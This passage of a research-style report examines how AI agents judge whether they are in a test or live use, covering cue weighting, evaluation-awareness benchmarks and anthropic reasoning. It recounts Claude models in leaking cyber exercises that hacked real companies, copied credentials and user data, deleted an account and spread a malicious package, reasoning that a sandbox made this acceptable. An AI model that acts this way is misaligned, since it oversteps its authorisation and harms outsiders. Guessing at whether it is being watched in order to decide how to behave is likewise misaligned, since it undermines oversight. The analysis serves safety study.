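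### Reading individual cues

Network cues distinguish a sealed test from a leaking test or live use, because only the last two reach the real internet. Task cues distinguish live use from both kinds of test. In a leaking test, the task therefore looks like a test while the network looks like live use. An agent that combines these cues into a single impression of how test-like its surroundings are will tend to misread a leaking test.

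For each cue, the agent needs two probabilities. The figures below are invented, but the reasons behind them are not specific to these numbers.

| What the agent observes | Sealed test | Real internet | Ratio in favour of the real internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date later than its training data | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| A certificate that checks out against a public authority | 0.001 | 0.90 | 900 |
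| A certificate from an unfamiliar authority | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| A reply that seems too fast | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| An obscure resource it remembers is there | 0.01 | 0.70 | 70 |
| An obscure resource it remembers is missing | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| User data that look made up | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

People use a model after its training data end, so a later date is expected in live use and is no sign of staging. Most sealed tests also show a later date because their machines run on ordinary clocks, so the date barely helps distinguish a test from live use. Claude Mythos 5 nevertheless took the year 2026 as proof that its surroundings were staged. It seems to have compared the clock with the period it knew about rather than the period when people would be running it. A date well before the end of the training data would be much more informative, because few real clocks are years slow.

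A *certificate* is a file in which an authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a named site. The builders of a test can create their own authority and set the test machines to trust it, so the agent learns little from its machine accepting a certificate and much more from checking who signed the certificate. To pass as a site with a genuine public certificate, the builders would need that site's private key or the authority's help. An unfamiliar authority is weaker evidence that the situation is a test, because many company networks intercept encrypted traffic and substitute their own certificates, and some authorities are newer than the agent's training data.

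Response times are hard to interpret because the agent seldom knows where a server is. A signal takes about 0.2 seconds to travel through 20,000 km of optical fibre and back, so a faster reply cannot have come from the far side of the world. But replies that seem too fast are common on the real internet, because large sites keep copies of their pages close to their users, and a proxy may return a stored copy or refuse a request without forwarding it.

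A missing resource is also weak evidence about whether the situation is real. If an agent looks for a file store it remembers and finds nothing, it may be in a replica whose builders left the store out, or the owner may have deleted the store since the training data were collected. Finding an obscure resource is much stronger evidence that the situation is real, because the builders of a replica would have had no reason to copy it.

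Real systems also contain tidy or odd data, such as demonstration accounts and abandoned experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 was doing a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise when it attacked the real company, and it found users such as "ctf@example.com" in the company's database. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them there. If so, earlier runs of the test had leaked onto a real system and made it look like part of the exercise to later runs.

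In this table, the cues that favour a sealed test are all weak, and two of those that favour the real internet are strong. This is generally because the real internet can look fake for many ordinary reasons, but it takes a lot of work to build a fake that looks real in every way. An agent that counts the cues on each side instead of weighing them will overestimate the chance that it is in a sealed test.

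Task cues need the same treatment. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet task whose instructions mention that someone will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as decisive evidence that the task was artificial. GPT-5.4 judged the task practical, reasoning that real work also comes with review criteria. The models read the same words but disagreed about how often such words occur in real use. The transcript did come from a benchmark, but this does not show GPT-5.4 was wrong to treat the remark as weak evidence.

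The UK institute distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, such as fake-looking tool output. A model may reasonably suspect a test when it gets a high-stakes task that nobody yet uses models for. Once people do use models for such tasks, the same request will also appear in live use, so its likelihood ratio will move towards 1. A model that earlier learned to treat the request as a sign of a test may then mistake real work for a test.

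### Stretching the simulation hypothesis

An agent that believes it is in a simulation can explain away any contrary reply by supposing that the simulation includes whatever the reply shows. If it finds a public package index and then working email providers, it concludes that the simulation has those too. Each addition excludes the simulations that lack the new feature, so the remaining hypothesis is less probable than the one the agent started with, even though a sufficiently good simulation would produce the same replies.

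Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent encounters ten features of the real internet one after another. Given the features it has already seen, each new one has a 50% chance of appearing in a sealed test and a 95% chance on the real internet. The probability of seeing all ten is then about 0.1% in a sealed test and 60% on the real internet. Together, the ten features favour the real internet by about 600 to 1, even though each one favours it by less than 2 to 1.

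The agent can consider sealed tests of every quality, a hypothesis with a high prior but a low likelihood because most such tests would not give these replies. Or it can consider only perfect replicas, which would certainly give the replies but are very rare. Both methods give the same answer. An agent makes a mistake if it combines the high prior of ordinary sealed tests with the high likelihood of perfect replicas. With the earlier rates, it will then keep the probability of a leak at one in 1,000 whatever it finds, because it has assumed that no reply could count against a sealed test.

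Companies work hard to make tests of AI systems realistic. Staff at the UK institute, for example, reconstructed Claude Code's tools and context management by intercepting its requests. This is a fair reason for an agent to assume that perfect replicas are more common for AI systems than for people. But the agent still has to commit to a rate and apply it to the particular reply, because a simulated coding session is much easier to produce than a working copy of the internet. The agent can test its reasoning by naming, before its next query, a reply that would make it less confident that the situation is simulated. If it can't name one, its confidence doesn't come from the replies it receives.

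### Cues with a common cause

As with repeated probes, the agent has to work out each cue's likelihood ratio given the cues before it, because different cues often come from one underlying fact. In the package index example, the first reply had a probability of one in 10,000 in a sealed test. Suppose the agent next opens a search engine and finds today's news. Anyone who built a replica of the index may have built a search engine too. If one in five such replicas comes with one, the second reply multiplies the odds that the situation is real by 5, from 10 to 1 to 50 to 1. If the agent instead treated the second reply as another event with a probability of one in 10,000, it would raise the odds to 100,000 to 1.

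The same error can just as easily favour a simulation. A single proxy can cause unfamiliar certificates, fast replies and missing resources by substituting its own certificates, answering from memory and blocking some addresses. Suppose that 90% of sealed tests and 30% of real networks have such a proxy, and that nothing else produces these signs. Each sign then favours a sealed test by 3 to 1, and so do all three together, because the agent has learned only that there is a proxy. Treating the signs as independent and multiplying their ratios would wrongly give 27 to 1.

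Before multiplying, the agent can ask whether one fact would explain several of its cues, and how probable that fact is under each hypothesis. It can also look for a query whose reply would not depend on that fact.

### How well models tell tests from live use

Researchers have measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, but not whether they can recognise a leaking test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Li and colleagues describe this study as the first systematic measurement of the ability, and most of the other work builds on it.

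The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen transcript from live use, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best result in the 2025 study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

*EvalDetectBench* updates this design with 413 test transcripts, 333 transcripts from real use, and twelve models as judges. Each judge reads a transcript and answers up to five yes/no or either/or questions, such as whether the request seems to come from a genuine need. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Li and colleagues chose each judge's questions separately from a list of 20, because questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. Results ranged from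 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did best, so models released since may well do better.

These scores partly reflect cues that have little to do with testing. Li and colleagues had six models write the assistant's side of real coding conversations and judge one another's transcripts. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. But when the researchers removed the original answers and had each judge write its own, the user requests from the Claude conversations looked the most test-like. The judges had been responding to the style of the answers, which doesn't show whether the request was real.

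The wording of the question also matters. On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the motive was to measure performance, but it nearly always answered that the transcript had an artificial origin. Both answers can be right, since a benchmark may contain a useful task. A single answer about being "in a test" therefore may not show whether the model was answering about motive or origin.

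The UK institute's study found that models were much worse at detecting evaluations when the simulated tasks matched real ones. Its staff took logs of their own work with Claude Code, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran those tasks again in a simulated environment. They then showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was more likely to be the evaluation. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than chance. All of them could tell that the institute's scenarios about sabotaging safety research were more test-like than real sessions, apparently because of the task itself.

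Detection seems to depend at least as much on the test as on the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, many test transcripts are short questions from well-known benchmarks, while coding sessions are more common in the transcripts from real use. A judge can therefore do well by recognising the kind of task, but that wouldn't help if an operator had copied the task from live use.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tried to separate genuine recognition from sensitivity to format. They first ran 37 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 500 chat transcripts from the 2025 set. Twenty-four models beat chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training to follow instructions raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. A tenfold increase in size raised them by only about 0.07, and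 extended reasoning gave no reliable gain.

They then used 5,733 prompts in which both tests and real requests could have either a benchmark format or a casual one. The best score fell to 0.622. Instruction-trained Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, and instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. These models identified over 90% of the benchmark-formatted tests but got almost none of the benchmark-formatted real requests right. In the original transcripts, format and purpose were correlated, and the models had learned the format. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the result may not hold for frontier models. It does show that a good score on one collection of transcripts may not transfer to another.

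A model's activations may also carry information about tests that the model never mentions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one stating that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator, to find a direction in the activations that separated the two kinds of prompt. At the best layer, the same direction also separated ordinary user prompts from those of an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models.

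The models' answers seldom mention this. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to benchmark prompts from each model and had GPT-5.4 rate them for signs of awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for most of the models a random direction predicted about as well. However, pushing the activations towards the evaluation side during generation made three of the four models tested this way mention evaluation more often, so the signal can affect what a model writes.

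The internal result has the same weakness as the transcript studies, because the honesty benchmark and the user prompts differ in format as well as purpose. Heidari and colleagues' control with random directions does not rule out the possibility that the result reflects format. The result on silence is more secure. If a model hardly ever mentions a test while taking one, its silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so an operator cannot infer from it that the model believes its situation is real.

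None of these studies included leaking tests. Under their scoring, the correct answer in such a run would be "test", so a model with a perfect score would confidently answer "test" even while connected to the real internet. To find out whether agents can recognise a leak, researchers would have to vary the connection while keeping the task and the prompt the same.

### Why a good ranking is not calibration

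AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged. Suppose a model gives every test a 98% probability of being a test and every live run 97%. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, even though it gives a very high probability of being a test to runs that are live.

Asking a model whether it is in an evaluation may make it more inclined to answer yes. Li and colleagues chose their measure partly because it depends on how the scores rank, and the ranking stays the same if the question raises all scores about equally. But an agent also needs the probability that it is in an evaluation. In the experiment with six models as authors, the average score for real conversations was 0.41 when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the answers, 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. These scores are shares of answers to two questions, not stated probabilities. Reading them as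 probabilities would imply that about half of this real use was a test.

AUROC also does not depend on the share of tests among the runs, but the correct probability that a run is a test does. For example, a detector that flags 80% of tests and 20% of live runs (again, invented numbers) has an AUROC of 0.80 in every row of this table, and a flag always has a likelihood ratio of 4.

| Share of runs that are tests | Probability of a test if flagged | Probability of a test if not flagged |
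|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 55%, as in *EvalDetectBench* | 83% | 24% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 96% |

A model calibrated on an even mix of tests and real runs would report an 80% chance that a flagged run is a test. If only one run in 100 were a test, a model that took every flag to mean a test would be wrong about 96% of flagged runs. A model can therefore lose its calibration when it is moved from a benchmark to a product, even if it detects tests just as well. The operator can correct for this by multiplying the likelihood ratio by the new prior odds, provided it knows what share of the product's runs are tests.

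An AUROC implies a rough likelihood ratio if we assume that the scores for tests and for live runs follow bell curves of equal width. A transcript with the average score for tests then favours a test by about 4.5 to 1 at an AUROC of 0.89, and by only 1.6 to 1 at 0.76. A strong prior can easily outweigh this evidence, which is also much weaker than a reply that only one sealed test in 10,000 could give. An agent with access to a network may therefore learn more from one well-chosen query than from its general impression of the task.

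Training may teach a model to expect the wrong share of simulated runs. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That habit would usually be right during such training. If 99% of runs were simulated, as in the last row of the table, even a run that raised no flag would have a 96% chance of being a simulation. But in a product where 1% of runs are tests, an agent with the same habit would misjudge nearly every run it was unsure about.

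## Which prior to start from: counting runs, queries and copies

To correct for the share of tests, an agent estimating how likely it is to be in one has to choose whether to count runs or queries. The two methods give different shares whenever tests and live runs differ in length.

Suppose an operator runs an agent 100 times. Ninety runs are tests in which the agent makes 5 queries each, and ten are live runs in which it makes 50 each.

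| Unit | In tests | In live use | Share in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Queries | 450 | 500 | 53% |
| Third queries | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Sixth queries | 0 | 10 | 100% |

An agent that knows it is making its third query should put the chance of live use at 10%, because every run has exactly one third query. At its sixth query it should be certain that the use is live, since no test has a sixth query. The 53% is the average of these answers over all 950 queries. Of those, 500 are among the first five of their run, and 10% of them are live. The other 450 come later and are all live.

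Knowing the query number resolves the conflict because the agent could then be at no more than one moment in each run, so counting moments is the same as counting runs. The conflict returns if the agent loses count, for example when compaction replaces its record with a summary that omits the number of queries. The agent may then read the same text at query 3 and at query 40. Knowing the query number only roughly removes only part of the conflict. If the agent knows that it is somewhere in its first ten queries, it could be at any of 450 test queries or 100 live ones, so the probability of live use is 18% if it counts queries and still 10% if it counts runs.

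The presence of a summary can itself be informative. If the software compacts only after 20 queries, an agent that finds a summary in its context must be in a live run. An operator can avoid the problem with a query counter that survives compaction.

An agent could read the operator's full list of 100 runs and still not know which entry is its own, so knowing everything about the other runs can't replace the counter.

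### When the number of moments depends on the answer

In that example, all 950 queries take place. The case is harder when an operator starts only one run, with a 10% chance that it is live, because 50 queries will take place if it is live and only 5 if it isn't. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that has lost count of its queries should put the probability that it is in a live run at 10% or 53%.

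Arguments about which prior to start from usually use the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that erases her memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Halfers, such as the philosopher David Lewis, answer 1/2. Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and knew that she would wake up either way, so she learns nothing new by waking. This answer is harder to accept when she considers what day it is. It is certainly Monday if the coin landed heads, but only half likely to be Monday if it landed tails, so Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 2/3 given that it is Monday. The researchers could delay the toss until Monday night without changing anything she experiences, and she would then be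 2/3 confident, given that it is Monday, that a fair coin will land heads.

Thirders, such as Adam Elga, answer 1/3. Elga argued that if Beauty learned it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely, so "Monday and heads" is as probable as "Monday and tails". If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so "Monday and tails" is as probable as "Tuesday and tails". That makes three equally likely possibilities, and the coin landed heads in only one. The answer also matches the long-run frequency, since about a third of all wakings would follow heads if the researchers repeated the experiment many times.

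Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, describes a version in which the coin lands heads 99% of the time, and Beauty wakes once after heads but 9,900 times after tails. She goes to sleep almost certain of heads and knows that she will wake up either way. Yet a thirder who follows Elga's argument has to accept that she should wake up 99% certain of tails.

Halpern attributes the difficulty to not knowing the time rather than to forgetting. The same problem arises for someone who forgets nothing but cannot feel time passing, and who hears that the experiment is over after one round or two. A language model that waits for a reply without a clock is in much the same position. He compares two rules for such agents. The by-run rule gives each run its ordinary probability, however many moments in it look alike to the agent. The by-moment rule gives every such moment the full probability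 of its run, then rescales so that the total is one. In odds form, the by-moment rule is

odds of live use = prior odds × (matching moments if live / matching moments if a test)

where a matching moment is one that the agent cannot tell from its present one. For the single run, this gives 1/9 × 50/5 = 10/9, or 53%. The by-run rule omits the last factor and stays at 10%. Halpern proves that the rules agree exactly when every run the agent considers possible has the same number of matching moments, as is the case for an agent that knows its query number.

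He also rejects the first step of Elga's argument because it equates the probability of heads given that it is Monday with the probability of heads on *learning* that it is Monday. He describes a version in which Beauty sometimes finds out on Monday what day it is. The by-run rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 once she finds out, but 2/3 if she only supposes that it is Monday. Halfers who follow this rule needn't be overconfident about a coin that nobody has tossed yet, but they must give up the idea that learning something means conditioning on its content.

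Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers the arguments for 1/3 conclusive, including one based on a bet that Beauty can take at every waking. The bet pays her $2 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. If she gives heads a probability of 1/2, each bet appears to lose 50 cents on average, but if she always accepts, she gains an average of 50 cents per experiment, because tails pays twice. In Halpern's analysis, the bet shows only that the payments are per waking. If the researchers pay once per experiment, heads and tails are equally good guesses. A halfer can also take Neal's bet, knowing that it pays twice after tails.

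Halpern's approach makes clear what each number measures, but it gives the agent two answers. For many purposes that is enough, because the operator can say which one it needs. The agent should say 53% if the operator checks calibration over every answer in its logs, and 10% if the operator counts one answer per run.

### Counting observers

Under Nick Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption*, an observer should reason as if it were a random sample from all observers in its *reference class*, the group it counts itself among. The best argument for it comes from cosmology. In a large enough universe, somebody makes every possible observation, including every misleading one, so the fact that someone made a particular observation isn't evidence of anything. If scientists treat themselves as random observers, they can trust their instruments, because most observations are not misleading. An agent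 needs a similar principle if its operator runs millions of copies. Some sandboxed copy will eventually receive almost any reply, so the agent should ask how often a typical sandboxed copy would receive the reply it got.

Nothing settles which moments belong in the agent's reference class. Suppose an operator's runs each have a 10% chance of being live, independently of one another, and an agent that has lost count treats its current moment as a random draw from that class. If the class contains only the moments in its own run, it should say 10%. Including the moments in one other run raises the answer to 17%, including nine other runs raises it to 40%, and including 99 raises it to 51%. The agent has to decide whether to count these other runs, even though they may have nothing to do with it. But if it belongs to a large fleet and counts every run, its answer will be close to the thirder's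 53%, so the dispute makes little practical difference.

The assumption also leads to the Doomsday Argument. A person alive today is roughly the 60 billionth human. A random human is more likely to be born this early if a few hundred billion people will ever live than if hundreds of trillions will. It follows that humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. Neal calls this absurd, mainly because the result changes with the reference class. Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, but Neal objects that a prior expresses beliefs about the world and a reference class does not.

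An agent that counts only its own run will make the same argument at its third query. A randomly chosen query is the third with probability 1/5 in a test and 1/50 in a live run, so the agent will divide the odds of live use by ten and report about 1%, even though 10% of third queries are live.

The *self-indication assumption* cancels this effect. It says that an observer should take its own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. Neal shows that when an observer makes both assumptions, the size of the reference class drops out, provided the class includes everyone who could have the same evidence:

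P(hypothesis | evidence) ∝ P(hypothesis) × number of observers with this evidence if the hypothesis is true

The agent then gets 53% when it has lost count, 10% at its third query and 100% at its sixth, whichever reference class it uses. These match the shares in the first table, which is a good reason to prefer the combination.

Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher is an objection to self-indication. Suppose two cosmological theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies about ten intelligent species and the other ten trillion. A philosopher who accepts self-indication will consider the second theory a trillion times more likely, and will dismiss almost any experiment against it as fraud or error. By the same reasoning, an agent that doesn't know whether its operator runs ten copies of it or ten million would be almost certain of ten million before looking at any evidence. Neal accepts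 the philosopher's conclusion if the theories disagree about how densely observers occur in a universe of a given size, but he thinks nothing clear follows if they disagree about the size of the universe.

### Conditioning on every memory

Neal would abandon both assumptions. In *full non-indexical conditioning*, an observer conditions on the fact that someone with exactly its memories exists, and ignores the further information that it is that someone.

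Neal illustrates the method with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and one gets heads, tails, tails. If she conditions only on someone having recorded this sequence, 20 subjects are about seven times as likely as one. If she also conditions on her age, hair colour and opinion of rice pudding, 20 subjects become 20 times as likely as one, because each additional subject is another chance for someone exactly like her to take part. She would get the same factor of 20 by reasoning that an experiment with 20 places was 20 times as likely to recruit her.

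The prior an agent in a single run should start from depends on how varied its surroundings are. Suppose the agent's context at each query shows one text, drawn at random from a list of equally likely texts. A live run has 50 chances to produce the text the agent sees, and a test has 5.

| Texts on the list | Chance that this text appears in a live run | Chance that it appears in a test | Probability of live use |
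|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 10 | 99% | 41% | 21% |
| 100 | 39% | 4.9% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 52% |

Neal's method gives the halfers' answer when all moments are identical and the thirders' answer when almost no two are alike. Real agents are usually in the second case, because their contexts are full of long, unpredictable output.

The method's main attraction is that it needs no reference class and amounts to ordinary conditioning on all the evidence. But it gives weight to details that seem irrelevant. Showing the agent a random number at each query would raise its probability of live use from 10% to nearly 53%, whatever the number was. Earlier in this report, a belief that moved in the same direction after every possible reply was a sign of a mistaken update. A defender of the method can answer that the earlier check assumed one reply per run, whereas here a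 live run produces 50 numbers and a test only 5. Even so, it is strange that a random number should be evidence about whether the agent's situation is real.

Neal limits the method to universes that are unlikely to contain two observers with exactly the same memories. This restriction is reasonable for people but less so for language models, because operators can restart a model from the same recorded context as often as they like.

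### Copies

Suppose an operator replays one moment from a live run 100 times. There are then 101 moments with the same context, and the agent in any one of them has a 1 in 101 chance of being the original. Thirders and most halfers can agree on this if the agent knows about the replays. If it doesn't know whether anyone will replay the moment, the number of matching moments again depends on whether someone does, and thirders and halfers disagree.

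Operators also choose which moments to replay. Anthropic resampled its incidents from points just before the models took harmful actions, so those moments have many copies while most uneventful ones have none. An agent about to do something harmful could infer that it is probably in a replay, where nobody will get hurt. But the agent in the original run has the same context, so it would wrongly draw the same conclusion and cause real harm.

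Copying can also give a typical agent a misleading history. Suppose 10% of 1,000 robots see a red light, and someone replaces each of these with ten copies that share its memories. There are now 1,900 robots, and 53% of them remember seeing a red light, although only 10% of the original robots saw one. An operator would create the same bias by letting agents branch into several copies whenever they made early progress. Most of the copies would remember an early success and would overestimate how easy the task is unless they corrected for the branching.

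No fixed correction works for every kind of copying. Suppose that at each step, a robot in state A changes to state B, and a robot in state B becomes two robots, one in each state. If the process starts with one robot in state A, then after two steps half the robots remember A, B, A and half remember A, B, B. After three steps, only a third remember starting with A, B, A. No single probability for A, B, A matches the share of robots that remember it at both times.

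Whether the robots later copy themselves matters too. If a fair coin puts each robot into state A or state B, and the robots in state A then duplicate themselves, two-thirds of the resulting robots will remember landing in A. If those in state B duplicate themselves instead, only a third will. The coin is fair in both cases, but a robot has to know the copying policy to predict what most of its successors will remember.

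### Ordinary selection

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that none of this requires special principles for observers. The puzzles stay the same if you replace the people with balls, wolves or a language model with sensors. They are all about drawing conclusions from a sample without knowing how it arose.

The statistical theory of length-biased sampling covers many such cases. Suppose the gaps between buses are 8 or 16 minutes, equally often. A passenger who turns up at random is twice as likely to arrive during a long gap as during a short one, so her average wait is 6 minutes and 40 seconds, longer than half the average gap, which is 6 minutes. For the same reason, a random query is likely to come from a long run.

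Whether to make this correction depends on the sampling procedure. Burock imagines one box with a single marble and another with 100. If someone picks a box at random and takes a marble from it, the marble is equally likely to come from either box. If she picks at random from all 101 marbles, it almost certainly comes from the box of 100. A monitor can choose when to question an agent in either of these ways. In the fleet of 100 runs, if the monitor picks a run at random and interrupts it at a random query, the chance that the agent is in live use is 10%. If it picks a random query from the combined logs, the chance is 53%. An agent that knows which method the monitor used can start from the matching figure, without needing a theory of observers.

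Burock's approach is less successful when nobody chose the moment. He compares the Presumptuous Philosopher to picking a box first, arguing that only one universe is actual and its observers were bound to find themselves in it. The same reasoning would keep the agent in a single run at 10%. But thirders deny that an observer can take its present moment for granted, and there is no physical sampling procedure that could prove them wrong. Burock accepts that the selection process in these puzzles is indeterminate. He usefully shows that the difficulty is not peculiar to observers, but he does not resolve it.

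### Moments when something looks odd

Agents also select moments themselves, since an agent may question whether its situation is real only when something looks odd. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model began testing whether the internet was real only after its assigned target had shut down. Such an agent should start from how often situations are real when something looks odd, not how often they are real overall.

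Suppose one test in 1,000 leaks. One sealed test in ten contains a single odd moment, and a leaking test contains 20, because the real internet keeps contradicting what the operator said. (The rates are invented.)

| Unit | In sealed tests | In leaking tests | Share in leaking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 999 | 1 | 0.1% |
| First odd moments | 99.9 | 1 | 1% |
| All odd moments | 99.9 | 20 | 17% |
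| Second odd moments | 0 | 1 | 100% |

An agent that asks itself whether a test is leaking and answers "only one test in a thousand leaks" is using the wrong row. It should put the probability of a leak at 1% the first time something looks odd and be certain of a leak the second time. If it has forgotten whether it asked before, the by-moment answer is 17%. An agent should keep a tally of how often it has asked, because if it treats every odd moment as its first, it will stay at 1% through all 20 odd moments.

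An agent that starts from the base rate for odd moments should not count the oddness again, because that rate already accounts for it. The agent can still update on the details, such as whether the reply looks more like a network fault or a real server. The selection can also work the other way. If crude imitations caused most of the odd moments, the fact that the agent asked the question would be evidence of a sealed test.

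### What training teaches a model to expect

Language models probably do not calculate their priors by counting runs. They may have picked them up in training, which is how Anthropic suspects its models acquired any tendency to assume they are in a simulation. Its evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Anthropic searched for episodes in which a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable.

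It found this in about one in 4,000 of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes. They were concentrated in tasks that used mock websites and applications, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, Mythos 5 had access to a colleague's credit card but not one of its own. It wrote that buying a ticket with the card might be financial misuse, but did so anyway because it was in a sandbox. The model was right about the sandbox, so training gave it no reason to doubt such conclusions.

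These figures do not measure the lean itself, because a model could assume that it is in a simulation without using this as an excuse, or use the excuse only when it has good evidence. The rates also do not fit a simple version of the hypothesis. In the affected families of tasks, the rate for Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged the behaviour. Claude Opus 5 had a higher late rate, 0.21%, but took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs of a simulated hacking exercise, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

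Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in its incidents. But it found that a version of Mythos 5 trained on more environments designed to teach appropriate boundaries averaged about 2.8 for such reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with about 4.1 for the released version. The added environments were presumably artificial too, so the share of simulations in training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A more direct test would be to train copies of a model on different shares of simulated episodes, then give them all the same ambiguous evidence.

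If most of a product's runs are live, the share of simulations in training is the wrong prior, even if the agent knows that share exactly. The agent can do better by counting only runs with prompts like its own. If its prompt describes a hacking exercise, most such runs may well be tests, and the base rate it needs is the share of those tests that leak.

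## How Claude models mistook the real internet for a simulation

In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during four cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a secret piece of information, the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, made all four. All four were leaking tests. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

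| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it concluded | What harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and its command to abort the task failed | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | It gained control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | The company was real but part of the exercise | It copied credentials and user data, and deleted a user's account |
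| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan involved publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software | PyPI and the rest of the internet were simulated | Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | The internet was a sealed replica | It broke into one unrelated company's system before it recognised the company as real and stopped |

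Only the last two models mistook the internet for a simulation. The other two wrongly believed they had permission to attack. The Opus 4.6 version never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Better evidence that a system is real can correct the belief that it is simulated, but not the belief that its owner has agreed to an attack.

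### How Anthropic's explanation changed

When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, it considered them closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Its prompts had ruled out internet access, so it thought the models had arguably been reasonable to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic inferred what the models believed mainly from their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

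Hua (2026), in *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, doubted that a chain of thought could establish what a model believed. Hua thought it about 80% likely that all three models had rationalised unreasonably, adopting whatever belief let them continue the task. Hua suggested inserting a contrary thought into the record to see whether the attack stopped, examining the models' activations, and replaying the incidents with other models. A commenter on the post said that Anthropic's account, if true, would mean that Mythos 5 cared about harm and was just confused, but that there was far too little information to believe the account yet.

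A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It still listed the test set-up as a contributing cause, and it advised test builders to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first instruction applies whether or not the connection is open. The second is a claim about the environment, and if it is false, the model has to reconcile it with every reply that contradicts it.

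By 9 September, Anthropic had run several of the tests Hua had suggested and had found the fourth incident. It concluded that the models had reasoned with bias and acted recklessly, and that its own claims about what Claude believed had been too strong because they relied only on what Claude said. It also maintained that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off from the internet. Both explanations can be true, because the open connection made harm possible and the models' reasoning determined whether they caused it.

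### The research model's tests

The internal research model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5, is the most useful case for studying the inference because it deliberately tested whether the internet was real. After about 470 actions on its assigned target, it found that the target was unresponsive, looked for it elsewhere and ended up on the public internet. It then wrote roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) about whether this internet was real, while sending queries.

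In one query, the model checked the certificate authority that its machine trusted. The fingerprint of the authority's certificate, a short code calculated from the certificate's contents, exactly matched the publicly known one. The model correctly read this as a sign of the real internet. The match alone is weak evidence, because someone building a sandbox would probably start from ordinary software that already includes the genuine authorities. The genuine certificates that outside providers presented during this period were much stronger evidence, because a sandbox can hardly fake them.

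Another reply suggested the opposite. A request that had succeeded earlier now returned "not found" in 0.155 seconds, which the model judged far too fast for a real round trip through its proxy. But 0.155 seconds is long enough for three or four round trips to a server a few thousand kilometres away, and the proxy might have answered the request itself.

The model also looked for a well-known public file store and found it missing. It took this as a sign of a simulation too.

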